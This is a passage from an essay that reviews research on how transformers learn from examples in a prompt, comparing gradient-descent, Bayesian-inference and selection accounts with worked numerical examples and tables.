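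Now suppose the label of the second example is −4 instead of 4. The sum of yᵢxᵢ is 2 − 8 = −6, so one step sets w to −0.6, which gives a prediction of −1.8. The attention layer computes 2 × 3 + (−4) × 6 = −18, and a tenth of that is also −1.8. If the correct label is always twice the input, −4 is false and the right answer is still 6. Neither procedure distinguishes true labels from false ones, so the false label changes both predictions.

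Softmax attention does not give the same result. It turns the scores 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, so its output is a weighted average of the labels, about 3.9 for the original examples. An average of 2 and 4 cannot reach 6, whatever the scores are. Other parts of a network could make up for this, but the simple derivation does not apply directly to the attention heads of most language models.

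### Networks built by hand

The construction also assumes that each token contains both an input and its label, whereas in an ordinary prompt the label comes after the input. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that an extra attention layer can copy the two into one token.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved a similar result for ordinary transformer layers, including softmax attention. They built the computation from simple operations such as copying entries between positions and multiplying them. A fixed number of layers is enough for one gradient step on one example, and the network's vectors need to lengthen only in proportion to the length of the input vectors.

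They also built a network for ridge regression, which uses a formula to find the weights that fit the examples best, subject to a penalty λ on large weights. With a single weight, the formula is

w = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / (Σᵢ xᵢ² + λ)

With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, which finds the best fit. Transformers can therefore run at least one standard algorithm besides gradient descent, and the proofs do not show which, if either, a trained network would use.

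Each token in a language model can attend only to earlier ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, describes an analysis in which this restriction turns the construction into online gradient descent, which takes the examples one at a time. Its step size does not shrink, so it may never settle on the best fit.

### Small transformers trained on regression

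In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights only on numerical problems. For each prompt, they drew a new random rule, a vector of 20 numbers, and used it to label random inputs. The network had to predict each label from the examples before it. Twenty examples are enough to determine the rule exactly. The network's normalised squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, compared with an average of 1 for always answering zero.

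The network must have learned a procedure for working out a new rule from examples, because recalling a similar rule from training would not explain its accuracy. It was trained on 32 million rules, and Garg and colleagues calculated that even the one closest to the rule in the prompt would have left an error of about 0.2.

One of the simple methods used for comparison estimates w by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ, which is the same as taking one gradient step from zero with a step size of 1/n. The network did far better, so it was not just taking one plain gradient step. Similar networks learned to predict from examples generated by small neural networks and decision trees. With 100 examples of a decision tree, they did better than standard algorithms for learning trees. All of these tests measured predictions, which do not show what algorithm produced them.

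von Oswald and colleagues compared weights as well as predictions. They trained a single layer of linear attention on regression problems with ten examples each, and compared it with one gradient step whose size they had tuned. The two had the same error and made almost the same predictions. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the hand-built ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights performed just as well. When the inputs were larger than any in training, the layer and the gradient step also got worse in the same way.

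This is strong evidence about that layer, but a single layer of linear attention can implement few other methods. *Beyond the Black Box* cites a proof that, for inputs drawn from a normal distribution, one gradient step is the best such a layer can do. Earlier proofs had shown only that weights implementing gradient-based methods exist. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) asked whether training would find such methods. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), they proved that the best weights carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Preconditioning adjusts the step size separately for different directions, which allows faster progress when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others.

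Deeper networks differed more from plain gradient descent. Trained networks with five layers of linear attention outperformed five steps of it. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant they named GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every layer so that later steps make faster progress. To get this match, they had to tune a step size and a transformation strength for each layer, ten numbers in total. Networks with softmax attention also resembled gradient descent, though less closely.

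Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers of different depths on inputs of eight numbers and compared their predictions with those of several standard algorithms. A one-layer network matched a single gradient step better than it matched the other algorithms, but the match was not close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. When the researchers added noise to the labels, the best match was ridge regression with the penalty that statistical theory recommends for that amount of noise.

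Someone who sees only the predictions can easily infer the wrong algorithm, as the one-weight example shows. The table gives five methods' predictions for the input 3, based on each of three pairs of examples.

| Method | (1, 2) and (2, 4) | (1, 2) and (2, −4) | (1, 2) and (3, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, size 0.1 | 3 | −1.8 | 6 |
| Two gradient steps, size 0.1 | 4.5 | −2.7 | 6 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 5 | 3 | −1.8 | 4 |
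| Least squares | 6 | −3.6 | 6 |
| Copying the label of the nearest input | 4 | −4 | 6 |

One gradient step and ridge regression agree in the first two columns, and would agree for any labels as long as the inputs were 1 and 2. They differ only in the column where the second input is 3. In that column, four of the five methods give the same answer.

Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes to recover two intermediate results from the network's activations, the sum of the products yᵢxᵢ and the weights that fit the examples best. The sum became recoverable at about layer 7 and the weights at about layer 12. This suggests that the network gradually builds a rule from its examples, but it doesn't show which algorithm the network uses, because both gradient descent and ridge regression use the sum. The probes also had to be nonlinear, although the hand-built networks store these quantities in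 a form that a linear probe could read.

### Optimisers that next-token prediction can produce

These networks trained only on lists of examples, so it is less surprising that they learned a method for using them. Language models train on continuous text, most of which does not consist of labelled examples.

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, used a training task closer to that of a language model. Their networks had to predict the next item in a sequence of vectors. In the simplest version, each vector s came from multiplying the one before it by a hidden matrix and adding noise. Every sequence had a new matrix, so a network could predict well only by working out the matrix from the sequence itself. The researchers expected training to produce an internal process that adjusts an estimate Φ of the matrix to reduce

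L(Φ) = ½ Σₜ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²

They call such a process mesa-optimisation, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced for optimisation that a trained network carries out, as opposed to the optimisation that trains it.

After training, a single layer of linear attention carried out one gradient step on this quantity almost exactly. The researchers reproduced six-layer networks with a formula that used 16 numbers per attention head instead of 3,200. They then tested complete seven-layer transformers with softmax attention, whose error fell with sequence length in nearly the same way as that of a hand-built seven-step algorithm. They had tuned that algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the networks, which makes the match more impressive. The algorithm differs from seven steps of plain gradient descent because most of its steps transform the data so that one final gradient step ends close to the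 best fit.

A rival explanation of in-context learning is that networks use induction heads, circuits that find an earlier point in the sequence resembling the current one and copy what came next. This requires attention to focus sharply on the best match, which linear attention cannot do. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced softmax layers with linear ones, one at a time. When the vectors were long enough, replacing any layer after the first made very little difference, so these networks were probably not relying on sharp retrieval. The first layer did need softmax, because it copied each vector to the next position to form pairs of inputs and targets.

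The researchers then gave the networks lists of inputs and labels, which the networks had never trained on. Their predictions improved with more examples but remained worse than those of ordinary regression, because the first layer paired every item with the one after it. It paired each input with its label, but also each label with the unrelated input that followed. In the capitals prompt, this would be like trying to predict the question about Peru from the answer "Nairobi". The networks were fitting the whole sequence, only half of which a person would regard as the task. Performance improved considerably when the researchers trained a special separator token to put between examples.

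These results show that next-token prediction can produce an internal optimiser that nobody intended. But the sequences were lists of numbers generated by fairly simple equations. Von Oswald and colleagues describe them as far from language, and say more work is needed to establish whether the same happens outside such controlled settings.

### Language models and text

The best-known attempt to extend the idea to text is by Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* They start from the way gradient descent changes a matrix of weights. For each example, it adds a term made from an error signal eᵢ and the input xᵢ. The total change therefore affects a new input in this way:

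ΔW x_q = Σᵢ eᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

This also has the form of linear attention, with the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues apply the correspondence in reverse. Attention to the examples in a prompt adds a similar sum to a model's activations, so they interpret the values in that sum as "meta-gradients" and the process as implicit fine-tuning.

The argument is weak in the reverse direction, from attention to gradient descent. The signal eᵢ in gradient descent comes from comparing a prediction with a label, but the value in attention is the product of the value matrix and a token's vector, which may have nothing to do with an error. Dai and colleagues introduce the meta-gradients by analogy and do not derive them from a measure of error. The same algebra would apply to a network with random weights.

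The argument therefore depends heavily on the paper's experiments, which used two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights and six classification datasets. The researchers put up to 32 examples in a prompt, and separately fine-tuned each model on the same examples in the same order, with one step per example. Of the answers that a model got wrong without examples but right after fine-tuning, the prompts also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one.

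High accuracy can account for some of this overlap. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model got 92.7% right with examples in the prompt, so it would probably have got most of the answers that fine-tuning corrected right anyway. It got 91.8% of them. The overlap is harder to explain this way on a five-way sentiment task, where the model got 45.0% right overall but 66.7% of the answers that fine-tuning had corrected. On the film reviews, however, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 70.5% to 73.9%, far below the 92.7% reached with examples in the prompt, although the two procedures are supposed to be the same.

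Dai and colleagues also measured whether prompts and fine-tuning changed the output of the attention layers in the same direction. Their score is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.186 in the smaller model and 0.225 in the larger one, compared with almost exactly zero for random changes.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in this measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled the outputs to a standard length before calculating the changes, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Deutch and colleagues show that two random changes score about 0.25 if they are large enough. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average fell to 0.102.

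They also ran the comparison on untrained networks, which could not learn in context. On the five datasets with results for both, the trained model averaged 0.086 and the untrained one 0.088, so this score is not evidence of anything the model learned to do. The trained model did score higher on a corrected measure of changes in where the model attends, averaging 0.22 compared with 0.15.

Deutch and colleagues identify a more basic difference. During a forward pass, each layer's computation depends only on the layers below it. In ordinary fine-tuning, the change to a layer's weights also depends on the layers above, because training measures the error at the final output and passes it back through them. They devised a version of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns only from that. This version resembled in-context learning more closely, raising the average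 similarity from 0.102 to a still low 0.167. They conclude there is little evidence that prompts act like fine-tuning of the model itself, although a weaker relationship might hold.

They also point out that researchers use "gradient descent" for two different things. In the regression experiments, it means improving a small rule that exists only in the network's activations, such as the single weight w. Dai and colleagues mean gradient descent on the language model's own weights, which is a far more complicated calculation, so the regression results provide little support for their claim.

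Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, question whether the hand-built networks resemble real ones. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero if the vectors were as long as those of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. The real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But a network could do the same calculation with few zeros if it spread each input and label across many entries of its vectors, which weakens the objection.

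The hand-built layer's dependence on the number of examples is a mismatch that is harder to explain away. The layer averages the error over the examples, so one of its weights has to contain their number, but a trained model can handle two examples or twenty with the same weights. Shen and colleagues also followed GPT-J through part of its training and found that its ability to learn from examples stayed about the same while its weights kept changing. Many different sets of weights must therefore support in-context learning, so a proof about one set is little evidence about the others.

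They also argue from the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the examples' contributions, so their order makes no difference. Language models' answers do depend on order. Kossen and colleagues, for example, found that later labels outweighed earlier ones. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent is also sensitive to order if it takes the examples one at a time, as it did in Dai and colleagues' experiments. Shen and colleagues had tested such versions too. They put eight examples in ten orders, and the 7-billion-weight LLaMA's answers varied considerably more when the examples were in its prompt than when it had trained on them.

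Shen and colleagues also compared the model's ten most probable tokens after each procedure. These overlapped more between two prompts with the same examples in different orders than between either prompt and fine-tuning. With eight examples, fine-tuning reached only 42% accuracy on news topics, and it needed 512 to reach 69%. Shen and colleagues suggest that prompts work with so few examples because the model recognises a task it has already learned.

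These comparisons do not rule out every form of gradient descent. The fine-tuning went through the examples 200 times, which is very different from taking a few steps within a forward pass. A model might also be adjusting a small part of itself that the researchers did not identify. They tried only the value matrix of one layer at a time, and say that searching every part would take too much computation. They describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis, which seems fair given their evidence.

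### Treating the context as a change of weights

In 2025 a team at Google Research found an equivalence that holds exactly in standard transformers. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the effect of a context on a model's output is identical to the effect of removing the context and changing certain weights. The weights are those of the network that follows attention in each layer. In the simplest case, let W be the first matrix of that network, A(x) the output of attention for a token x without the context, and A(C, x) the output with it. The smallest change to W that makes up for removing the context is

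ΔW = W [A(C, x) − A(x)] A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

For example, suppose W is the single number 4 and the context raises the output of attention from 2 to 3. The next step then produces 4 × 3 = 12 instead of 4 × 2 = 8. Without the context, the model would produce the same 12 if W were 6, because 6 × 2 = 12. The formula gives this change in W as 4 × 1 × 2 / 4 = 2.

Dherin and colleagues confirmed the result in a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, where the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. They also express the changes as a series of gradient steps, one per context token, but acknowledge that this form follows from algebra, because any series of changes to a matrix can be described as gradient descent on some suitably chosen quantity. The result holds for any prompt, even one without a task, and for any weights, including those of an untrained network.

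An equivalence this general cannot show that in-context learning is learning. A calculator set to multiply by 4 gives 12 when someone types 3. It would also give 12 if the multiplier were 6 and the person typed 2. Typing 3 instead of 2 therefore has the same effect on the answer as changing the multiplier from 4 to 6, but the calculator has not learned anything.

The change of weights also differs for every token the model processes, so no single set of weights contains what the model learned from the examples. Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces one new set of weights that the model applies to every question. Dherin and colleagues approximated the separate changes with one fixed change, which worked on new inputs if they had calculated it from enough other inputs. They did this only for a one-layer transformer trained on regression.

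Their other experiments, which provide more relevant evidence, compared the implicit weight changes in a transformer trained on regression with real fine-tuning on the same examples. Both reduced the error on new inputs by similar amounts and changed the weights in similar directions. This does not follow from the algebra, since most series of changes would not reduce the error. But this result is again about regression, where earlier work had already found behaviour like gradient descent. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) builds on the same theory.

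Other recent work extends the comparison to classification and to learning from scored outputs. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with softmax attention may learn to classify by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the dot product xᵢ · x_q with a more flexible measure of similarity. Kaneko and Baldwin prove that attention can combine outputs in proportion to their scores. This is similar to REINFORCE, a training method that makes a model's outputs more likely in proportion to their rewards. Their proof requires particular weight matrices, and the correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions.

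### Whether premise three needs gradient descent

Even if language models turn out not to use gradient descent when they process examples, they could still be learning, as premise three states. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, observe that in-context learning looks from the outside like any other learning algorithm, because it takes a set of examples and returns predictions for new inputs. They note that ordinary least squares also fits this description, although it can compute its answer from a formula, without iterative steps. In Akyürek and colleagues' experiments, the deep networks' predictions matched those of least squares, and the shallowest networks' predictions were closest to those of a single gradient descent step. It would be odd to say that only the shallowest networks learned, when the deep ones predicted better.

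However, a definition this broad also covers some calculators. Many scientific calculators can fit a line to data that the user types in and use the line to predict new values. The line minimises squared error, so in one sense the calculator optimises, yet few people would say that its internal states have acquired functions concerning the data. Optimisation was meant to distinguish in-context learning from what a calculator does, but in this sense it does not. A defender could answer that an engineer gave the calculator its formula, while a language model acquired its procedure because the procedure worked in training. That is a real difference, but it comes from training, not from the prompt.

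Correction in several steps would help the argument more. In a network that works this way, each layer changes the provisional rule by an amount that depends on the rule's remaining errors. The final activations have their values partly because earlier ones fitted the examples badly. Fine-tuning shapes weights in a similar way, and Coelho Mollo and Millière count it as a process that can confer functions. A network that used a formula would make no such series of corrections. The algorithm therefore matters little to whether a model learns from its examples, but it could matter to whether the examples select some of its activations over others.

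Researchers have found good evidence of such correction in small networks trained on regression and on artificial sequences, but not in language models processing text. The 2025 version of the argument does not depend on gradient descent, but it still requires evidence that a forward pass favours some activations because of their effects. The experiments on text do not provide that evidence.

Even if language models did correct themselves in this way, they would correct themselves towards the labels. With the false label −4, the first gradient step moved the prediction for the input 3 from 0 to −1.8, and the second moved it to −2.7. Further steps would bring it closer to −3.6 and further from the true answer, 6.

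## Whether in-context learning has a target of its own

The 2025 version of the argument about prompts requires a target, a quantity that the model increases or decreases as it runs, but does not require gradient descent. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an outer loop, in which training adjusts the weights across the many tasks implicit in ordinary text, and an inner loop, in which a forward pass applies those weights to the task in the current prompt. They think the model constructs an objective from its examples in the inner loop, and that optimising this objective should "dynamically select activation patterns" that serve it.

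### What would make a target non-trivial

A target is too easy to find if any quantity will do. Take whatever answer a model gives to each prompt, and define a score of 1 for that answer and 0 for every other. The model then maximises its score perfectly, but so does a pocket calculator or a model with random weights. To say something substantial about in-context learning, a proposed target should meet four conditions:

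1. Researchers can specify it without first looking at the model's answers.
2. It predicts how the model will respond to new prompts.
3. It differs from next-token likelihood, the quantity that pretraining increased.
4. Some state inside the model corresponds to it, and changing that state changes the answers.

The made-up score fails the first two conditions because nobody can write it down until the answers are known. Reynolds sets a similar test for the account of corrective control. Its categories should be fixed in advance and should predict new combinations of tasks and sources of information without refitting.

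The third condition comes from the argument itself. If next-token likelihood is the only target, a prompt adds no new standard of success. The fourth condition separates systems that optimise from those that optimisation has only shaped. A key is the second kind, because a locksmith filed it to fit its lock and it does not search for a better fit itself.

### The next token, the labels and the truth

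Next-token likelihood is easy to specify and predicts a great deal about language models, but it fails the third condition by definition. It may also fail the fourth. Training is a search for weights that predict text well, but a forward pass can use those weights without doing any searching.

Fit to the labels in the prompt is a better candidate for a target in small networks trained on regression. Researchers can write down the squared error on those labels in advance. Von Oswald and colleagues could predict their networks' answers from it, and the networks' weights matched a procedure for reducing it. This error also differs from next-token likelihood because it is measured on labels already in the prompt. Reducing it is a means of predicting the next label, but it is still a target in its own right.

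Fit to the labels does not meet the second condition in language models. A model whose only target was to fit the labels would follow flipped labels as readily as true ones. Most models in the experiments did not, because the usual meanings of the label words also influenced their answers.

Truth is independent of the model's answers and differs from next-token likelihood. If truth were the target of in-context learning, models should resist false labels and avoid repeating their failures. But many models followed false labels at least partly, and having a failure in the context can make a model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models as agents that call software tools. Before a failed call appeared in the transcript, the models' most probable output never matched it. Once the transcript contained the call and its error message, their most probable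 output matched the call token for token in 19% of cases. Most of this effect came from having the call in the text. The models could sometimes use the error message, but the tendency to copy the call was stronger.

Larger models respond better to feedback, as GPT-5 did to a teacher's comments, so some trained models may well have truth or success as a target. But they would have had that target before the prompt. A list of capitals does not supply it, since a list with wrong entries such as "Cusco" and "Bergen" works in the same way as a correct one.

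### Inferring the latent task

The remaining candidate is the latent task, the unstated rule that would have produced the examples. It can explain why both the labels and the model's earlier training affect the answer. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) worked out the idea in detail in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*.

They suppose that every document in the training text has a hidden concept that governs which tokens tend to follow which. A biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model predicts the text better if it can infer the concept from what has come so far. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", the model infers the concept that the lines share and answers "Polish". For a finite list of concepts, the prediction is

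p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over the concepts. By Bayes' rule, the last factor is proportional to the concept's prior probability multiplied by the probability of the prompt under that concept.

Prompts differ from ordinary documents, since a biography rarely goes from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions still become as accurate as possible with enough examples, provided each example gives more evidence about the concept than the unusual format obscures. They also found that longer examples reduce the error even when the concepts are hard to tell apart, so the inputs help, not only the labels. This may partly explain why random labels reduced performance so little in Min and colleagues' tests.

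The proof applies to artificial text generated by a simple kind of random process, and it assumes that pretraining included the prompt's concept. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on such text and found that they learned in context, but only when the training text contained hidden concepts.

The capitals prompt with false answers makes a simple worked example. Suppose that the only possible tasks are "answer truly" and "give the common false answer", and that the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the first. A false example has a probability of 0.05 under the first task, since quiz writers make mistakes, and 0.8 under the second. After the line that gives Mombasa as the capital of Kenya, the odds are

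(9 × 0.05) : (1 × 0.8) = 0.45 : 0.8

The probability of "answer truly" is therefore 0.45 / 1.25 = 0.36. The line about Cusco multiplies the two sides by 0.05 and 0.8 again, which gives 0.0225 to 0.64, or a probability of about 0.03. If every answer that is not the common false one is true, the prediction for the next country changes as follows:

| False examples so far | Probability of "answer truly" | Probability that the next answer is true |
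|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| One | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Two | 0.03 | 0.23 |

Two lines of text made a mostly truthful model mostly untruthful without changing its information about Kenya or Peru. Lima is the capital of Peru under both tasks, and the model could not have assigned the probabilities 0.05 and 0.8 unless it could already distinguish Lima from Cusco. The examples showed the model which task it faced but gave it no new information about the world.

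That result depends on which possibilities the model includes. If one of them is that Poland has moved its capital, the label "Kraków" can make that possibility more probable. In Kossen and colleagues' experiment with private messages, the possibilities concerned how two people write, and true labels were evidence of how they write. Bayesian inference can therefore be about the world when the hidden variable is a fact about the world.

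In a list of well-known capitals, the hidden variable is what kind of quiz this is. Even this is a fact about the writer's purpose, which lies outside the text, and a model can get it wrong, for example when someone who meant to write an honest quiz makes two mistakes in a row. A state that tracked the kind of quiz might represent the writer's purpose, but that is very different from representing the capital of Peru.

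The latent task fits the third condition less well. For a predictor with these priors, the weighted sum in the formula is the best possible prediction of the next token. Inferring the task is a way to achieve high next-token likelihood, so it does not give the model a competing standard. The calculation also averages the predictions of all the tasks rather than searching for the answer that scores best by the standards of one.

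There is also evidence that language models are not strictly Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports a finding that they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. A learner with this property cannot expect its own next guess to shift its belief in a particular direction. In the worked example, the probability of a false answer is 0.125 at the start. If the model generated the first label itself, its belief in "answer truly" would have a 0.125 chance of falling to 0.36 and a 0.875 chance of rising to about 0.977. The average is 0.9, the same as the starting belief. A model whose belief drifted on average as it read its own answers would violate the property. Kossen and colleagues' finding that later labels outweigh earlier ones is further evidence that models are not strictly Bayesian. The Bayesian account may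 therefore be a good approximation to what models do without being exact.

### Choosing a known task or learning a new one

A prompt could teach a model more if the model could learn a task outside its list of known tasks. In the regression problems from the discussion of gradient descent, a network might have been trained on only two rules, w = 1 and w = 4, and then given a prompt with the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit w = 2. With a noise variance of 1, a Bayesian who considers only the two known rules gives w = 1 a probability of over 99.9% and predicts about 3 for the input 3. A Bayesian who allows any value of w, but considers values near zero more probable, uses ridge regression, which with a penalty of 1 gives w = 10/6 and predicts 5. The correct answer is 6. Further examples of the same rule would bring the second prediction closer to 6 but leave the first at about 3.

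Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a version of this problem with eight weights and varied the number of rules in the training data. With up to about 64 rules, the networks behaved like the Bayesian method with a fixed list, predicting well on the training rules and badly on new ones. Further training on the same rules brought the networks closer to the fixed-list method when the number of rules was below a threshold, somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer to ridge regression when it was above. Networks above the threshold solved problems with new rules almost as well as any method can.

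The networks that behaved like ridge regression were less accurate on the training rules than the fixed-list method, which is optimal for those rules. This doesn't show that they had a target that conflicts with the one in training, which would satisfy the third condition, because ridge regression minimises the same kind of error as training does, averaged over all possible rules instead of the ones in the training set. Raventós and colleagues have shown that a network can learn to predict labels for rules in general, but its target is still to predict labels.

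Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer an explanation of why networks learn the general method when the narrow one would do better in training. They treat a network's prediction as a weighted average of the two methods, and treat training as a process that changes the weights of the average. With N steps of training on D tasks, the log odds in favour of the fixed list are

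η = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

Here ΔL is the fixed list's advantage in accuracy on the training tasks, and ΔK^β is a penalty for its greater complexity, since the network has to store every task on the list. The complexity term dominates early in training, so the network generalises. The accuracy term grows with N, so a network trained for long enough may switch to the list and lose its ability to solve new problems, though a long list delays the switch.

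With only the three parameters α, β and γ fitted to the networks' outputs, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in those outputs in regression. It worked about as well for two other problems, including estimating the mix of balls in an urn. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even networks trained on many tasks kept moving slowly towards the fixed list, so they dispute one of Raventós and colleagues' claims. They also consider the word "non-Bayesian" misleading, because they think a learner that prefers simple methods can be approximately Bayesian and still pick the general one.

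These are good results on the second condition, but Wurgaft and colleagues obtained them without looking inside the networks. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked inside two-layer networks that predicted sequences in which each item depended only on the one before, according to one of K probability tables. To find which connections mattered, they replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the prediction changed.

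Networks trained on few tables pooled information from the whole sequence into a representation of which table was in use, and this representation changed how the later layers responded. A latent task can therefore exist as a state inside a network and affect its output, as the fourth condition requires. Networks trained on many tables instead searched for earlier occurrences of the current item and counted what had followed. This let them handle tables they had never encountered without first identifying the table. Gibson and colleagues note that the pooling circuit can also generalise in certain designs, so the division is not absolute. Still, in their networks the clearest representation of a task appeared when the network was choosing among tables it had seen in training.

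### Inferred tasks and new meanings in language models

Nobody can count the tasks in a language model's training text, so it's hard to say which side of such a threshold a given prompt falls on. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* tests the Bayesian account on language models more directly. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of a character answering questions such as whether it would do whatever it takes to get what it wants. The characters included a psychopath and a nihilist. The researchers also steered the model, and they predicted that the log odds of answering in character would be

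b + am + γN^(1−α)

where b reflects the model's initial reluctance, m is the strength of the steering, and N is the number of examples. Examples act as evidence, and steering acts as a change in the prior.

The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on data that had not been used for fitting. The formula also predicted how many examples the model needed before it switched to answering in character. The exponent 1 − α means that each further example counts for less than the one before. In the capitals example, each false line lowers the log odds of "answer truly" by about 2.77. If α were 0.5, two false lines would have the effect of only 1.41 lines, and the probability of "answer truly" would be about 0.15 instead of 0.03.

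Steering changed the answers in the predicted way, which is some evidence that a state corresponding to the concept has a causal role. The evidence covers only concepts with two values, and the formula fits averages over many prompts better than individual answers. Steering also had no clear effect in some models. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same steering could make "yes" more likely before a long conversation and less likely after it, which does not fit a constant shift in the prior.

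Examples can also change how a model represents individual words. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of words made by moving repeatedly from one word to a neighbour on the grid. As the list grew, the layout of the model's average activations for the words came to resemble the grid. When the words were days of the week in a scrambled order, the usual order remained the most prominent pattern in the activations, and the scrambled order appeared in less prominent directions.

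To measure the change, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose "apple", "car" and "bird" lie in a row, and their activations are the single numbers 0, 5 and 1. Counting each pair once, the energy is (0 − 5)² + (5 − 1)² = 41. If the activations change to 0, 1 and 2, the energy falls to 2. In Llama, the energy reached its lowest point shortly before the model became good at naming a valid next word. Copying neighbours from earlier in the list could not explain the improvement.

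Park and colleagues take this as evidence of implicit optimisation. The energy meets the first condition, because the experimenters chose the grid. But a quantity can fall steadily without any process that measures it and works to reduce it, as the temperature of a cup of tea does. The energy would be lowest if every word had the same activations, which did not happen. The experiment also compared longer lists with shorter ones, so it does not show steps towards a goal within a forward pass. When the researchers altered the main directions of the layout in a preliminary test, the model's predictions changed, so the layout probably has some causal role.

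That role seems narrow. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* repeated the grid experiment with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, then tested whether the models could use the grid. The models continued the list well when it was part of their own reply, but did much worse when it was in the user's message and they had to continue it in a separate reply, although the layout of their activations was just as good.

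In a second task, examples paired each word with the word two places below it on the grid, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The open-weight models got about 40% right on a grid of sixteen words. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so they could learn the rule but not apply it to a grid they had to infer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had some success with words arranged in a line but very little with words in a grid. Stronger models released since then may do better.

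A state with a narrow use can still have a function, as a frog's signal for flies does. But if the examples had given the model a new target, and its activations had changed to serve it, we would expect the changed activations to help with more than continuing the same list.

### Whether a forward pass selects its activations

A model with a target of its own would still meet only part of the argument's requirements. Under the fourth premise, optimising the target gives functions to activations. A function is an effect that explains why something persists, so an activation can get a function from a prompt only if earlier effects of activations of that type help to explain why the type persists.

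A single activation cannot meet this requirement. The model computes it once, for one token at one layer, and all its effects come afterwards. Later tokens cannot change it, so if "Incorrect" follows "Cusco", the activations at "Cusco" stay the same. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes that selection also requires variation. A forward pass produces only one version of each activation, so there are no alternatives to select from.

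A defender could look for competition in attention. A head that gives one earlier token a weight of 0.95 and another a weight of 0.05 in effect keeps the first and discards the second, which might count as selection on Garson's broad view. But the weights depend on how well each token's key matches the current query, not on how things went when the model used that token before. Being kept in this way does not give a token a function, just as being caught in a sieve does not give a pebble one.

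The Bayesian account suggests a stronger defence. Its rule for updating the probability of a task has the same form as a standard equation for natural selection:

new share = old share × fitness / average fitness

In the capitals example, "answer truly" starts with a share of 0.9 and has a fitness of 0.05, the probability it gives to a false label. The average fitness is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125, so its new share is 0.36, as before. Tasks that predict the labels well gain at the expense of those that don't. If a model had a separate state for each task, and strengthened or weakened it according to its past predictions, the states that persisted would do so because of what they had done. It would be hard to deny that this was selection in Garson's sense.

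However, a model can produce Bayesian answers without any such competition. At each new token, it might work out the most likely task afresh from the whole text, in which case the success of its earlier predictions would make no difference. To test this, researchers could replace the model's provisional answer about Peru while leaving the prompt unchanged, then check whether its later activations for the task change. They should change if earlier successes and failures influence the model, and stay the same if it relies only on the text.

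Even if the competition were real, a task's fitness would be the probability it gives to the labels in the prompt. The label "Cusco" would strengthen the states that predict false answers, just as "Lima" would strengthen the states that predict true ones. The states that survived would have the function of predicting this writer's labels.

### Functions inherited from training

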